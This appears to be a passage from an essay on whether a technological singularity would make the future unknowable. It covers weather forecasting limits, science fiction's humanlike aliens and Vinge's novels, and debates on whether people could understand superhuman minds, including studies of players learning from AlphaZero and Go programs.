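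These replies matter for forecasts made before a singularity because a superintelligence that wanted reliable results would have a reason to avoid or suppress chaos. Parts of the world might then become easier to predict than they are now, at least for someone who knew the superintelligence's goals.

### Did the weather limit move?

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave the two-week limit.

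In 1969 the mathematician and meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit on prediction. In the pinball game, better measurement always adds some time to the forecast. In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies may grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Measuring ever smaller eddies would then add less and less time. If one improvement added a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week and so on, the total would never exceed two weeks, however many improvements meteorologists made.

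Later estimates of the limit vary. In computer experiments described by Vonich and Hakim, it was about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports that scientists in Miami estimate that forecasts might reach 129 days, but probably no further.

Vonich and Hakim looked for better starting conditions. They ran GraphCast, a Google forecasting model trained on past weather records, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error, and ran the model again. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

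The adjustments reduced the error in ten-day forecasts by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic to fit 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, and they still showed some skill after 33.

This was a forecast of past weather, and the method used the known outcome to find the starting conditions, so it can't be used to forecast next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such conditions exist, and say that finding them in time for a real forecast remains an open question. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, a news report for *Science*, also stresses that the method has worked only on historical data.

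The adjustments may also have corrected mistakes in GraphCast itself. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings. This reduced its error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by changing the starting conditions. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. They now say their earlier evidence for a longer limit is in doubt because the adjustments may have been overfitted, meaning that they matched one stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

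These models may also lack the process that Lorenz thought caused the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the models' training data leave out small, fast changes, so the models learn the average effect of those changes but not the rapid growth of errors. In a simplified mathematical system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a model trained only on the large-scale variables than in the true system. The researchers also compared four versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only two days.

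Vonich and Hakim's best answer is that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere rather than another run of the same model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. Forecasts made before the weather happens would be a much better test. The current evidence doesn't establish that the atmosphere is predictable for thirty days, but it does make the two-week limit less certain than it once seemed. Estimates of the limits of prediction depend on current models and measurements, so they can change as those do.

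### If knowledge grows much faster

A defender of the unknowability claim can accept everything Popper and Deutsch say about new knowledge and still think a singularity special. Popper's limit on prediction depends on how many discoveries are made rather than how many years pass. If superhuman minds made discoveries a hundred times as fast as people do, forecasts that now fail after decades would fail after months. This would be an enormous change for someone choosing a career or designing a pension, even though new discoveries have limited prediction for as long as science has existed.

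The horizon set by chaos wouldn't shorten in the same way, because faster thinking doesn't make a pinball bounce more often or the errors in a weather forecast grow more quickly. Some discoveries would also have to wait for experiments, as Max More pointed out. Testing a thirty-day weather forecast would still take thirty days. The speed-up would therefore be uneven, and forecasts about slow processes would lose less of their range than forecasts about software or mathematics.

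The defender has another reply, which doesn't depend on speed. Popper's argument covers events only to the extent that new knowledge affects them, and today new knowledge has no effect on most of the universe. Astronomers can calculate where Mercury will be in a thousand years without knowing what anyone will invent. If superhuman minds could take Mercury apart, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, a forecast of its orbit would depend on what those minds learned and decided to do.

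Forecasts would fail sooner as discovery sped up, and fewer subjects would be safe from new knowledge as technology became more powerful. This supports the weak form of the unknowability claim but not a sharp boundary at the first superhuman mind, because both changes would happen whether or not any machine had yet surpassed the people who built it.

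## Whether humanlike aliens in science fiction show a habit or a limit of imagination

Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction, before he wrote about it as a forecaster. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee made far more intelligent by a link to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment, and Campbell rejected it as a story nobody could write. In 1993, Vinge described an "opaque wall" facing writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science. He wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed a setting for posthuman characters, but that now even empires of a few planets did.

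Science-fiction writers have mostly filled the future with people like us, but this does not show that they cannot imagine other kinds of mind. They may write humanlike characters out of habit. Readers sometimes treat this history as evidence for the unknowability claim, reasoning that if people who think about the future for a living have not pictured anything else, perhaps nobody can. To test that, someone could ask writers to imagine a mind unlike ours, or look for stories in which they already have.

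### What was wrong with the story?

*YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a short essay on a personal website, mentions two difficulties, either of which Campbell might have had in mind. One is that nobody can describe superhuman thought in terms that human readers can follow. The other is that plots go wrong when one character is far more capable than the rest. For example, a detective story would end too soon if the detective could name the murderer on page one.

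The plotting difficulty would exist even if every reader could picture the character perfectly. The same is true of a worry Vinge heard from comic book writers, who wondered how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Both are problems of craft, and we can learn little from them about what people can imagine.

The difficulty of description is more serious, although writers have ways around part of it. A crime novelist chooses the murderer first and plants the clues afterwards, so her detective seems much cleverer than she is. She can also spend a month on a reply that the detective gives in a second. These methods work well for a mind that is merely faster than hers, but not for an idea that she could never have had. She couldn't, for example, write out a character's eleven-line proof of a famous conjecture, though she could say that the character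 had found one.

However hard she tries, a novelist cannot supply the best ideas of a mind superior to her own. But she can still decide what the character wants, whether it sleeps, how many bodies it has and how it treats its neighbours. Older science fiction was usually conventional about these things too.

### New tools and old minds

Isaac Asimov based the fall of the Galactic Empire in his *Foundation* stories, which began in 1942, on Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome. In the television cartoon *The Jetsons* (1962), the father flies to work in a car that folds up into a briefcase, while his wife stays at home with a robot maid. The writers imagined new machines but kept the office job, the marriage and the manners of an American suburb.

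Aliens often had human minds as well. In a passage from H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) quoted in *Extraterrestrial Zoology* (Freitas, 1981), the first Martian has tentacles and fungus-like skin, but also two large eyes, a mouth and, "one might say, a face". The Martians invade because their planet is growing cold and they want ours. Wells compares them to the European settlers who had wiped out most of the people of Tasmania. He gave the Martians the motives of colonists to show British readers how colonists looked to the people they colonised, so the Martians' humanlike behaviour isn't evidence that he couldn't think of anything else.

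The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin complained in 1975 that science fiction's galactic empires came straight from the British Empire of 1880, and that its ordinary people existed only as masses for their superiors to lead. She thought this came from a lack of interest in people of other classes, races and cultures, so on her account the fault was a bad habit. She had already broken with it in *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), a novel about a society whose members have no fixed sex and can each be a mother to some children and a father to others.

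### Drawing animals from another planet

In studies published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked ordinary people to invent animals that might live on a distant planet. Most of the creatures had eyes, legs and a left side that mirrored the right, even when he told people to use their wildest imagination. He found a similar reliance on Earth animals in the work of science-fiction authors, and called the tendency "structured imagination".

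In a later experiment, Ward's group asked 71 students to imagine a planet very different from Earth, draw one of its animals and label the parts. Of the creatures, 99 per cent had at least one familiar sense organ, 97 per cent had at least one familiar kind of limb, and 91 per cent were symmetrical. When the students wrote down what had influenced them, 45 mentioned particular Earth animals. Only about a fifth mentioned other influences such as science-fiction books and films, so the students had not simply copied the genre's aliens.

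Ward explains these results by a "path of least resistance", in which people take the first example that comes to mind and alter it. To test this, his group asked 30 other students to list the first 20 animals they could think of. Leaving humans aside, the animals that more students listed also tended to be the ones that more people used as models for aliens, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). How typical an animal seemed made almost no difference. Humans were the exception, since only one of the 30 students listed them as an animal, but 12 of the 71 people based their alien on a human, more than on any other creature.

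In another of the group's studies, students gave the alien a more human body when they were told that it was intelligent, was emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs than when they got no such description. Hearing that a creature is intelligent therefore seems to make people picture it as more like themselves, so the word "superintelligent" may be a particularly bad starting point for imagining a mind.

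Instructions to be strange had less effect than one might expect. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, compared students who had no special instructions with others who had to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals, and the familiar features survived. In an experiment on imaginary fruit, Ward's group found a partial change:

| Instruction | Relied on Earth fruit | Average originality, from 1 to 7 |
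|---|---|---|
| None | 66 per cent | 2.57 |
| Be as creative as you can | 62 per cent | 3.12 |
| Use your wildest imagination and don't feel bound by Earth fruit | 48 per cent | 3.16 |

The drop to 48 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, though the drop to 62 per cent could easily be. Naming the habit and telling people to avoid it worked better than asking them to be creative.

People also changed familiar features when a task forced them to. The researchers asked students to invent tools for intelligent aliens and told about half of them that the aliens had no arms or legs. Handles appeared on 73 per cent of the tools from the unrestricted group but only 23 per cent from the restricted group, where many students added mouthpieces or harnesses. Yet the restricted group was no less likely to start from an Earth tool. They took a hammer, for example, and worked out how to hold it in the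 teeth. The writers of *The Jetsons* did much the same when they gave a suburban family a flying car.

### How much the drawings prove

Imagined creatures are still structured when people combine familiar animals, although a creature with a lion's body and an eagle's head seems to be an exception to Ward's account because it comes from no single animal. Shen and Gil (2023) argue in *How to Build a Hybrid* that people construct even these creatures according to five abstract patterns, defined by properties such as parts, symmetry and orientation in space.

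The experiments may exaggerate the tendency. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in such studies bring familiar examples to mind, as when the word "animal" makes people think of dogs. It used a made-up category of abstract shapes to reduce this problem. Ward's students also had to draw the creature so that a stranger could recognise it, which discourages anything too odd to draw clearly. They took part to satisfy a course requirement, so most had little reason to keep trying after their first workable idea.

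Imagining aliens that resemble Earth animals isn't necessarily a mistake either. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with lenses independently, because such eyes are useful wherever there is light. If animals on other planets have eyes too, the students who gave their aliens eyes made a good forecast. The experiments measure how much imagined animals differ from familiar ones, and a greater difference doesn't always make them more accurate.

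The biggest gap between these experiments and Vinge's problem is that the experiments concern bodies, while his problem concerns minds. A student can draw a humanoid alien and believe that its mind is nothing like ours, or draw a cloud and give it human emotions such as jealousy. The studies show that people have a strong and partly involuntary habit of starting from familiar examples, but not that trained writers with years to work would fail to get away from it. Even in a short exercise, about a third of the students gave no sign of starting from a particular animal. Their creatures scored higher for originality, at 4.34 out of 7 against 3.18, although they were about as likely to have eyes, limbs and symmetry.

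### What editors would buy

Published stories are also a biased sample of what writers can imagine. Readers need characters whose aims they can follow, and editors buy what they expect readers to like, so writers may be able to imagine stranger aliens than the ones that get published.

The University of Kansas has some of the form letters that Charles Hornig, managing editor of the magazine *Wonder Stories*, used to reject submissions in the 1930s. Each letter had a printed list of faults for him to mark, including "Not Enough Story", "Not Enough Action and Adventure", "Story Moves Too Slowly" and "Insufficient Science". Too much science was also on the list. An author who had imagined a truly foreign mind, with no quarrels or dangers that a reader could recognise, would have had trouble avoiding all of these faults.

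The objection is sound, but it has limits. Ward's students had nothing to sell, and they still drew creatures with eyes and legs. Magazines also published some very strange aliens if the rest of the story was exciting enough. Seven months after Hornig's letter of 15 December 1933, his magazine published Stanley Weinbaum's "A Martian Odyssey", which many critics consider the first story with a convincingly alien mind.

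### Four attempts at another mind

In Weinbaum's story, a chemist named Jarvis is stranded on Mars and travels with a birdlike creature called Tweel. Tweel learns a few words of English and uses them cleverly, but Jarvis can't learn Tweel's language because the words for things seem to keep changing. They meet a silicon animal that does nothing but excrete bricks and build pyramids around itself, and barrel-shaped creatures that push carts of rubbish into a machine while repeating a phrase they picked up from Jarvis, who never learns why. Tweel's actions show intelligence, though his reasons are often obscure. But his loyalty is entirely human. He stays beside Jarvis in a fight he could easily have escaped, which is probably why readers loved him.

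In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that covers a whole planet seems to be a single living thing and perhaps a mind. Scientists have studied it for generations and filled libraries with theories that explain nothing. The ocean sends the researchers living copies of people from their memories, including the narrator's dead wife, and nobody can tell whether this is a gift, an experiment, an attack or a reflex. One scientist remarks that people don't want other worlds, only mirrors. Lem describes the ocean's behaviour in great detail but attributes no thoughts to it, so the novel depicts the human failure to understand the ocean rather than whatever mind it may have.

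In *Golem XIV* (1981), Lem instead let the machine talk. The American military builds a computer to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and lectures human audiences on philosophy. It explains that it has to simplify itself to speak to them at all, and a still more capable machine won't speak to people. The lectures are ingenious, but Lem wrote them, so they contain only ideas that a clever man could have in 1981. Any thinking beyond that is asserted but not shown, like the eleven-line proof.

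Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens with the birth of Yatima, a mind grown from software without parents. Egan describes the process step by step, from the first patterns in the program to the moment Yatima realizes that one of the people it has been observing is itself. Later characters can edit their own values or slow themselves down to watch centuries go by. The novel describes another kind of mind from the inside, and attentive readers can follow it. But Yatima's strongest motive is curiosity, which readers share, and Yatima differs from humans more than it surpasses them.

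So writers can depict minds that differ from ours, but none of the four books shows that a writer can depict the thoughts of a mind far more capable than the writer's own. *Solaris* doesn't try, and *Golem XIV* succeeds only in part. The limit Campbell pointed to in his letter applies to minds that are superior to ours, not to those that are merely strange, so the many humanlike aliens of older fiction are very little evidence about it.

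Vinge's experience as a reader suggests that practice can extend the imagination. A few years before his 1998 reply, he had thought the wall opaque. In the reply, he said that Egan's stories about quantum mechanics had surprised him by going in a direction his ideas of progress had left out. He realised that his own optimism "might be homey and conservative".

### Ways of keeping superhuman minds out of the plot

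In a later version of his essay, Vinge suggested sorting space adventures by how their writers deal with superhuman machines. He admitted that writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance, and he had invented several of these tricks himself.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vernor Vinge keeps the singularity offstage. A few hundred people emerge from spheres in which time stands still to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. By the time of the main story, fifty million years have passed. Some survivors think humanity became something greater, and others suspect a massacre. The plot is a murder investigation among them, and their minds are like ours because they missed the singularity. This is the only one of Vinge's books that is fully consistent with the strong form of the claim that life after a singularity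 is unknowable, so it leaves the most important event in history unexplained.

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes physics instead. Its galaxy is divided into zones, and more powerful minds and machines can work in the outer ones. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where superhuman machines are impossible. Vinge wrote in 1998 that technical progress there levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers, live in the outermost zone. Vinge said he designed this universe as a playing field for trying out different possibilities.

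The same novel has one of the best answers to the charge that writers can't imagine other minds. Its Tines are doglike animals, and a single one is not very bright. Four or more form one person, whose thoughts pass between the members as high-pitched sound. When a member dies and a new one joins, the person's character changes. Two people can't stand close together without their thoughts getting mixed up, so their doors, armies and love affairs are different from ours. Vinge thought that merging selves would make our concepts of a person fail, but in the Tines he imagined such selves in practical detail.

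Vinge was less original about the more advanced civilisations just below the Powers. Damien Sullivan, in the mailing-list exchange with Finney and colleagues, pointed out that they trade goods that poorer regions can't produce, even when they understand them, for raw materials and art. He said rich Western countries deal with the rest of the world in the same way. Vinge set the next book in the series, *A Deepness in the Sky*, about 30,000 years earlier, before computers became sentient. He told Salon (1999) that the pace of real events had forced the change. His ideas from the early 1960s had stayed ahead of reality for twenty or thirty years, but by 1999 it was very hard to keep up. According to the SF Encyclopedia, his *Rainbows End* (2006) is set even closer to the present, in a near-future San Diego.

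Ted Chiang imagines life alongside superhuman minds without relying on a catastrophe or new physics. His very short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, takes the form of an article in a scientific journal. "Metahumans" have moved so far ahead in research that they no longer publish in any form ordinary people can read, so human scientists interpret translations of metahuman work and take apart metahuman inventions. Chiang gives quite a definite picture of this future without showing a metahuman or knowing any of their theories. People survive and still do science, but some of them wonder whether their work has any point.

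Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) continues its story past the singularity. Machines take apart the inner planets to build computers, and software descended from companies runs an economy in which unmodified people can't take part. Stross can depict these things directly because they involve energy, materials and trade, about which physics and economics still allow some predictions. He keeps readers' sympathy by following three generations of one family, with a divorce, a rebellious daughter and a scheming cat. He shows little of the minds at the centre of the new economy. His book and Chiang's suggest that a writer can imagine much of the world around superhuman minds without being able to imagine their thoughts.

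### What if the fiction was never about the future?

The literary critic Fredric Jameson thought the most revealing thing about science fiction was its failure to imagine the future. Jameson (1982), in *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?*, argued that the genre lets readers see their own time as the past of some other world, rather than showing them what is coming. When a writer tries and fails to describe a society truly different from ours, the failure shows how much the present limits what we can think.

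Jameson thinks the society we live in limits what we can imagine, whereas Vinge attributes the limit to the capacity of the human brain. On Jameson's view, people in another kind of society might imagine things that we can't. In a 1994 passage quoted in The Nation's *Utopia and Dystopia Are Twins*, he observed that people find it easier to imagine the ruin of nature than the end of late capitalism, and said that "perhaps" this was due to "some weakness of our imagination". If he is right, we might fail to picture even a future without superhuman machines, made by people no cleverer than ourselves.

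His thesis is hard to test, because a determined critic can find the author's own period in any book. The Hedgehog Review's *Fredric Jameson's Archaeologies of the Future* describes his later study of utopias as a meditation on how closely science fiction's aliens and impossible worlds remain tied to history. Some such tie is unavoidable, as Ward's group conceded about their drawings, because new ideas have to be built from existing knowledge. But an idea with familiar parts can still be strange as a whole, as quantum theory is, even though physicists built it from mathematics they already knew.

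Broderick (2012) worries about the subject matter rather than the writer. He asks what would happen if there were no more human history for fiction or futurism to model. Novels about kings, families and wars would then be wrong about the period after a singularity, however imaginative their writers, because it would contain none of these things.

Le Guin rejected the idea of judging science fiction as prediction. In an introduction she added to *The Left Hand of Darkness* in 1976, she wrote that science fiction describes instead. The novel's people, who have no fixed sex, were a thought experiment about men and women in her own day, so calling them a failed forecast would mistake their purpose.

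This is clearly true of Le Guin's novel and of Wells's Martians. It is much less true of the writers Vinge had in mind, who were trying to work out what technology might do, so when their extrapolations failed, they failed at something they were attempting. Some also made explicit predictions. Researchers have scored those of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which is a fairer test of their foresight than their plots. The evidence from fiction therefore has to be sorted by what each author was trying to do. That excludes a great many humanlike aliens, because their authors made them humanlike on purpose.

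### Gods and goldfish

Writers who avoid humanlike aliens often turn to other comparisons that are no less human. Vinge compared us to goldfish, and the magazine Reason quotes him as saying that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Only a human, who knows about both worms and music, could make this comparison, even though it sounds modest about human powers. A flatworm is unaware that there is anything it fails to understand. By casting us as the flatworm, Vinge also assumes that superhuman minds will do something rich and valuable that we are too simple to appreciate, when they might do something enormous and dull, such as calculating the digits of pi.

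Gods are an even more familiar model. A god in a myth has far more power than a person, but he also has a will, a temper and an interest in what people are doing. The Powers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* owe a lot to this tradition, and the 1993 paper describes a scenario in which unmodified people enjoy the appearance of being masters of "godlike slaves". Anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to things that lack them, is easier to spot in a Martian with a face than in the expectation that a superintelligence will despise us, pity us or want our obedience. A writer who replaces the Martian with a god is still imagining a human mind with more power.

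In 1998, Vinge suggested a much less humanlike picture of superhuman minds. Nielsen had compared people living alongside such minds to bacteria living alongside people, and Vinge replied that we might not recognise such a creation as an intelligence at all. We might take it for a force of nature, like the Zones in his own novel. Such a mind would have no face, and nobody would know whether it had wishes. Readers can easily grasp this possibility, but it gives a novelist no character to write about.

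## Whether people could understand minds more capable than their own

Vinge compared the coming change to the gap between people and the lower animals, which implies that superhuman minds would baffle us even if they tried to explain themselves, just as no explanation could make a goldfish understand a mortgage. If people were in that position, they would have trouble not only predicting such minds but also understanding them once the machines were running. Several people in the 1998 debate thought the comparison was mistaken about people, and one thought it also underestimated insects.

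### What goldfish lack

Hanson objected that the comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, on which no creature can understand anything far above it. He thought this ignored research in computing, psychology and animal behaviour showing that minds differ in many ways. In his view, goldfish don't understand us because they can't grasp anything abstract. If that is right, goldfish don't understand other goldfish either, and their failure to understand people has little to do with how much more intelligent people are.

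Hanson argued that our ancestors crossed an important threshold when they acquired general language. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones. A bee can dance to show other bees where the flowers are, but not to tell them that the flowers will be gone in a few days, whereas a sentence can express both. Whether one mind can understand the general nature of another would then depend mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. People can already think abstractly, and they can learn more about minds. As an example, Hanson noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers in a few years, when the machines barely existed.

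*Incomprehensible Minds* proposes using the concepts we have to describe "a zoo of possible minds" and work out which kinds somebody might want to build. It also mentions a complaint by older researchers that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. Researchers might keep returning to these concepts because they are the ones that matter or, as someone who believes in incomprehensible minds could argue, because the important ones are out of our reach.

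Hanson's argument is weaker where he uses computers as evidence. He wrote that even some very stupid programs can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail. But a program can follow any instruction its programmers can write without understanding it. A payroll program, for example, can apply the tax rules perfectly without having any concept of a tax.

In an exchange with colleagues, Finney went beyond his example of the butterfly that avoids people. He said that an insect probably understands nothing, so we learn little from its failure to understand people. He proposed a fairer test: whether the insect's simple model of the world works as well for people as it does for everything else. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do well by this test, since they thrive by living off us.

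However, evolution shaped these insects' behaviour over a very long time, and a cockroach that runs from footsteps may still walk into poisoned bait. The first superhuman minds would be new to us, as the bait is to the cockroach. Finney's test also measures prediction rather than understanding.

### People as universal computers

Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commentators, based a more ambitious argument on a result in the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if it has a description of the other's rules. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that these machines can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

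A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules as a computer. So, as Sullivan wrote in *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the Extropians' list, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". People who expect superintelligence to come from computers usually cite Turing's work to argue that a machine can do what a brain does. Sullivan thought it slightly incoherent for them to add that the machine will then become something no person could ever understand.

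On this view, greater minds differ from ours only in speed and memory, as a new processor differs from an old one. Sullivan saw no evidence of minds above ours that were different in kind, the way a computer is from a wristwatch. He pictured all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a tree growing inside it. A superior mind might be born knowing the whole tree and find our hardest theorems as obvious as counting. It could add branches faster than we could, but they would still be inside the square, where a patient person could follow them.

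Sullivan called this a "very vague thesis" and admitted that he might never know if he was wrong. If there were an idea that people couldn't have, they would have no obvious sign that it was missing.

Vinge gave up part of the position that Sullivan was attacking. He wrote that he didn't expect superhuman minds to discover why anything exists, or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. So his doubts about whether we could understand such minds don't depend on those minds escaping the limits of computation.

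In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch reaches a conclusion like Sullivan's, but he starts from explanation rather than calculation. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. If an explanation needs more memory or speed than a brain has, people can supplement it with computers. He compares the belief that some truths will always be beyond human understanding to belief in the supernatural.

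Turing's result gives only limited support to Deutsch's claim that a mind able to create some explanations can create or follow them all. Turing could prove his result because he had defined a machine exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so nobody has proved Deutsch's claim. It remains a conjecture, which his own philosophy allows.

### Simulating a thought without understanding it

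Suppose the human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the upper estimate that Restrepo cites. A person doing one of these operations a second on paper would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, to simulate one second of somebody else's thought. Sullivan could reply that this doesn't matter, because his argument is about what is possible in principle. But even if she lived long enough to finish, she would have an enormous pile of paper covered in numbers, and she probably wouldn't know whether the person had been thinking about lunch or about algebra.

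Objecting to Sullivan in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that even if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. A dog might learn to push the symbols of a Turing machine around correctly, but nobody would say the dog understood the program.

The philosopher John Searle had used a similar case in 1980 to argue that computers don't understand language. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules to answer questions in Chinese, which he couldn't read. Even if his answers were excellent, he would still understand no Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. Philosophers still dispute this reply, but even if it is right, it doesn't support Sullivan's argument, which requires the person with the pencil to understand.

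So Sullivan's argument fails as a proof. That doesn't show that any mind is beyond our understanding, but Yudkowsky gives two further arguments that one might be.

The first obstacle is size. A process might be so complex that no Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 internal states could reproduce it. The brain has only about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, so it could not represent the whole process at once. A person could store the rest on paper, but Yudkowsky argues that the brain would still have to notice how everything fits together.

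Size alone is a poor guide to what people can understand, though. A glass of water contains nearly 10^25 molecules, but physicists can explain why it freezes because they can ignore almost everything about each molecule. They could not safely ignore anything in Yudkowsky's process, but he questioned whether superhuman minds would use anything like it.

His second argument is better. A very capable programmer would remove every repetition from a program, making it shorter but harder to follow. Even a model with a few dozen parts might be too complicated for us to understand if all of them affected one another. Thirty parts can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. People usually make sense of complicated things by studying a few parts at a time, which fails when the behaviour depends on all the parts at once.

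Hanson answered that groups don't have the same limits as individuals. Sullivan remarked in the mailing-list exchange that reportedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Engineers can still build and repair one because somebody understands each part and knows roughly how it connects to the others. This works because the designers divided the aircraft into parts that people could understand. A mind that designed itself, or that engineers produced by training, might have no such divisions.

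Yudkowsky also thought a superior mind might notice finer details than we do. He wrote that six billion people who know a trillion words between them could lose to a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has discovered letters. This illustrates how a mind with little experience could be far ahead, but it also suggests that the advantage might not last. Finding an idea can take a much better mind than learning it does, and anyone who knows some words can quickly learn what letters are once somebody points them out.

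### Ideas that a mind cannot have

Some philosophers think a given kind of mind can never grasp certain ideas, even with unlimited time and teaching. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat cannot, and a human things that a monkey cannot. McGinn sees no reason why other minds could not understand things that are closed to humans.

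McGinn's main example is the link between consciousness and the brain. We can observe experiences by looking inward and brain cells by studying a brain, but neither method shows us both. He argues that neither can give us the concept that would connect experiences to brain cells, though the connection is not magical and another kind of mind might find it simple.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology that some questions are beyond human understanding. He calls these mysteries, and distinguishes them from problems, which people may be able to solve. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. In his view, the same inborn structure that lets children learn a language quickly must put other achievements beyond us, just as the genes that give us arms prevent us from growing wings.

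Both men have to account for a difference between us and the rat. The rat doesn't wonder about prime numbers, whereas McGinn can state the question he thinks we can't answer. People have also been wrong about such limits before. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were finding out by analysing starlight. A long failure to solve a problem is therefore some evidence, though weak, that the human mind can't solve it.

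Thomas Nagel's example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is harder for Hanson to answer. Nagel imagines a world in which everyone permanently has the mental age of nine. These people would have language and could discover a good deal, but they could never grasp general relativity, even though it would still be true. He asks why there shouldn't be minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond theirs. Nine-year-olds already have general language and can think abstractly, so meeting Hanson's threshold doesn't guarantee that a mind can follow every explanation.

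Deutsch could object that Nagel assumes the people he imagines can't learn more, which is the point in dispute. Real nine-year-olds grow up, and many adults who never learn relativity might have managed it with better teaching. Sullivan, who learned calculus at 13 without feeling especially gifted, blamed bad schools for much of what people fail to understand. Bad schooling is a fair explanation of why people differ so much, but it doesn't show that good teaching could overcome every limit.

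Even if some truths are beyond us, as Nagel makes plausible, some things about a superhuman mind might not be. A nine-year-old can't follow her mother's work on tensor calculus, but she understands that her mother wants to finish it before dinner. In the same way, people might understand what a superintelligence wanted, and why it needed a power station, without ever understanding its physics.

After reading Vinge's reply, Hanson granted that higher technologies might have "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer with a brain region for code, comparable to the one that lets us see shapes. She would notice a mistake in a program as easily as we notice a crooked picture. We couldn't share her experience, but a different style of thinking need not prevent explanation. The mathematician Bernard Morin, blind from childhood, helped work out how to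 turn a sphere inside out without tearing or creasing it, which most sighted people find hard to picture.

### What players learned from chess and Go programs

Chess and Go programs are far better than any human player, so researchers can test whether people learn from them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

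The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished one group of chess positions from another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was unlike what they found in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles.

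This is direct evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered. But the study had only four players and no untrained group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The four were also among the best players in the world, and an average club player might have learned nothing. A larger limitation is that the researchers discarded the concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could master. The discarded concepts are where one would look for cognitive closure, although people might be able to learn some that the weaker program couldn't.

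In a larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players in games between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived in 2016. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and were more often good.

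This compares two periods, so other changes might explain part of the improvement, although the timing makes the programs the most likely cause. The measure also doesn't distinguish moves a player has memorised from moves she understands. A professional who copies an opening from a program may not understand why it works. Still, both studies contradict a strict version of the animal analogy, in which people could no more learn from a more capable mind than goldfish can learn from us.

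People know the rules and goal of a game, so the studies provide less evidence about a mind whose aims and surroundings are also unfamiliar.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

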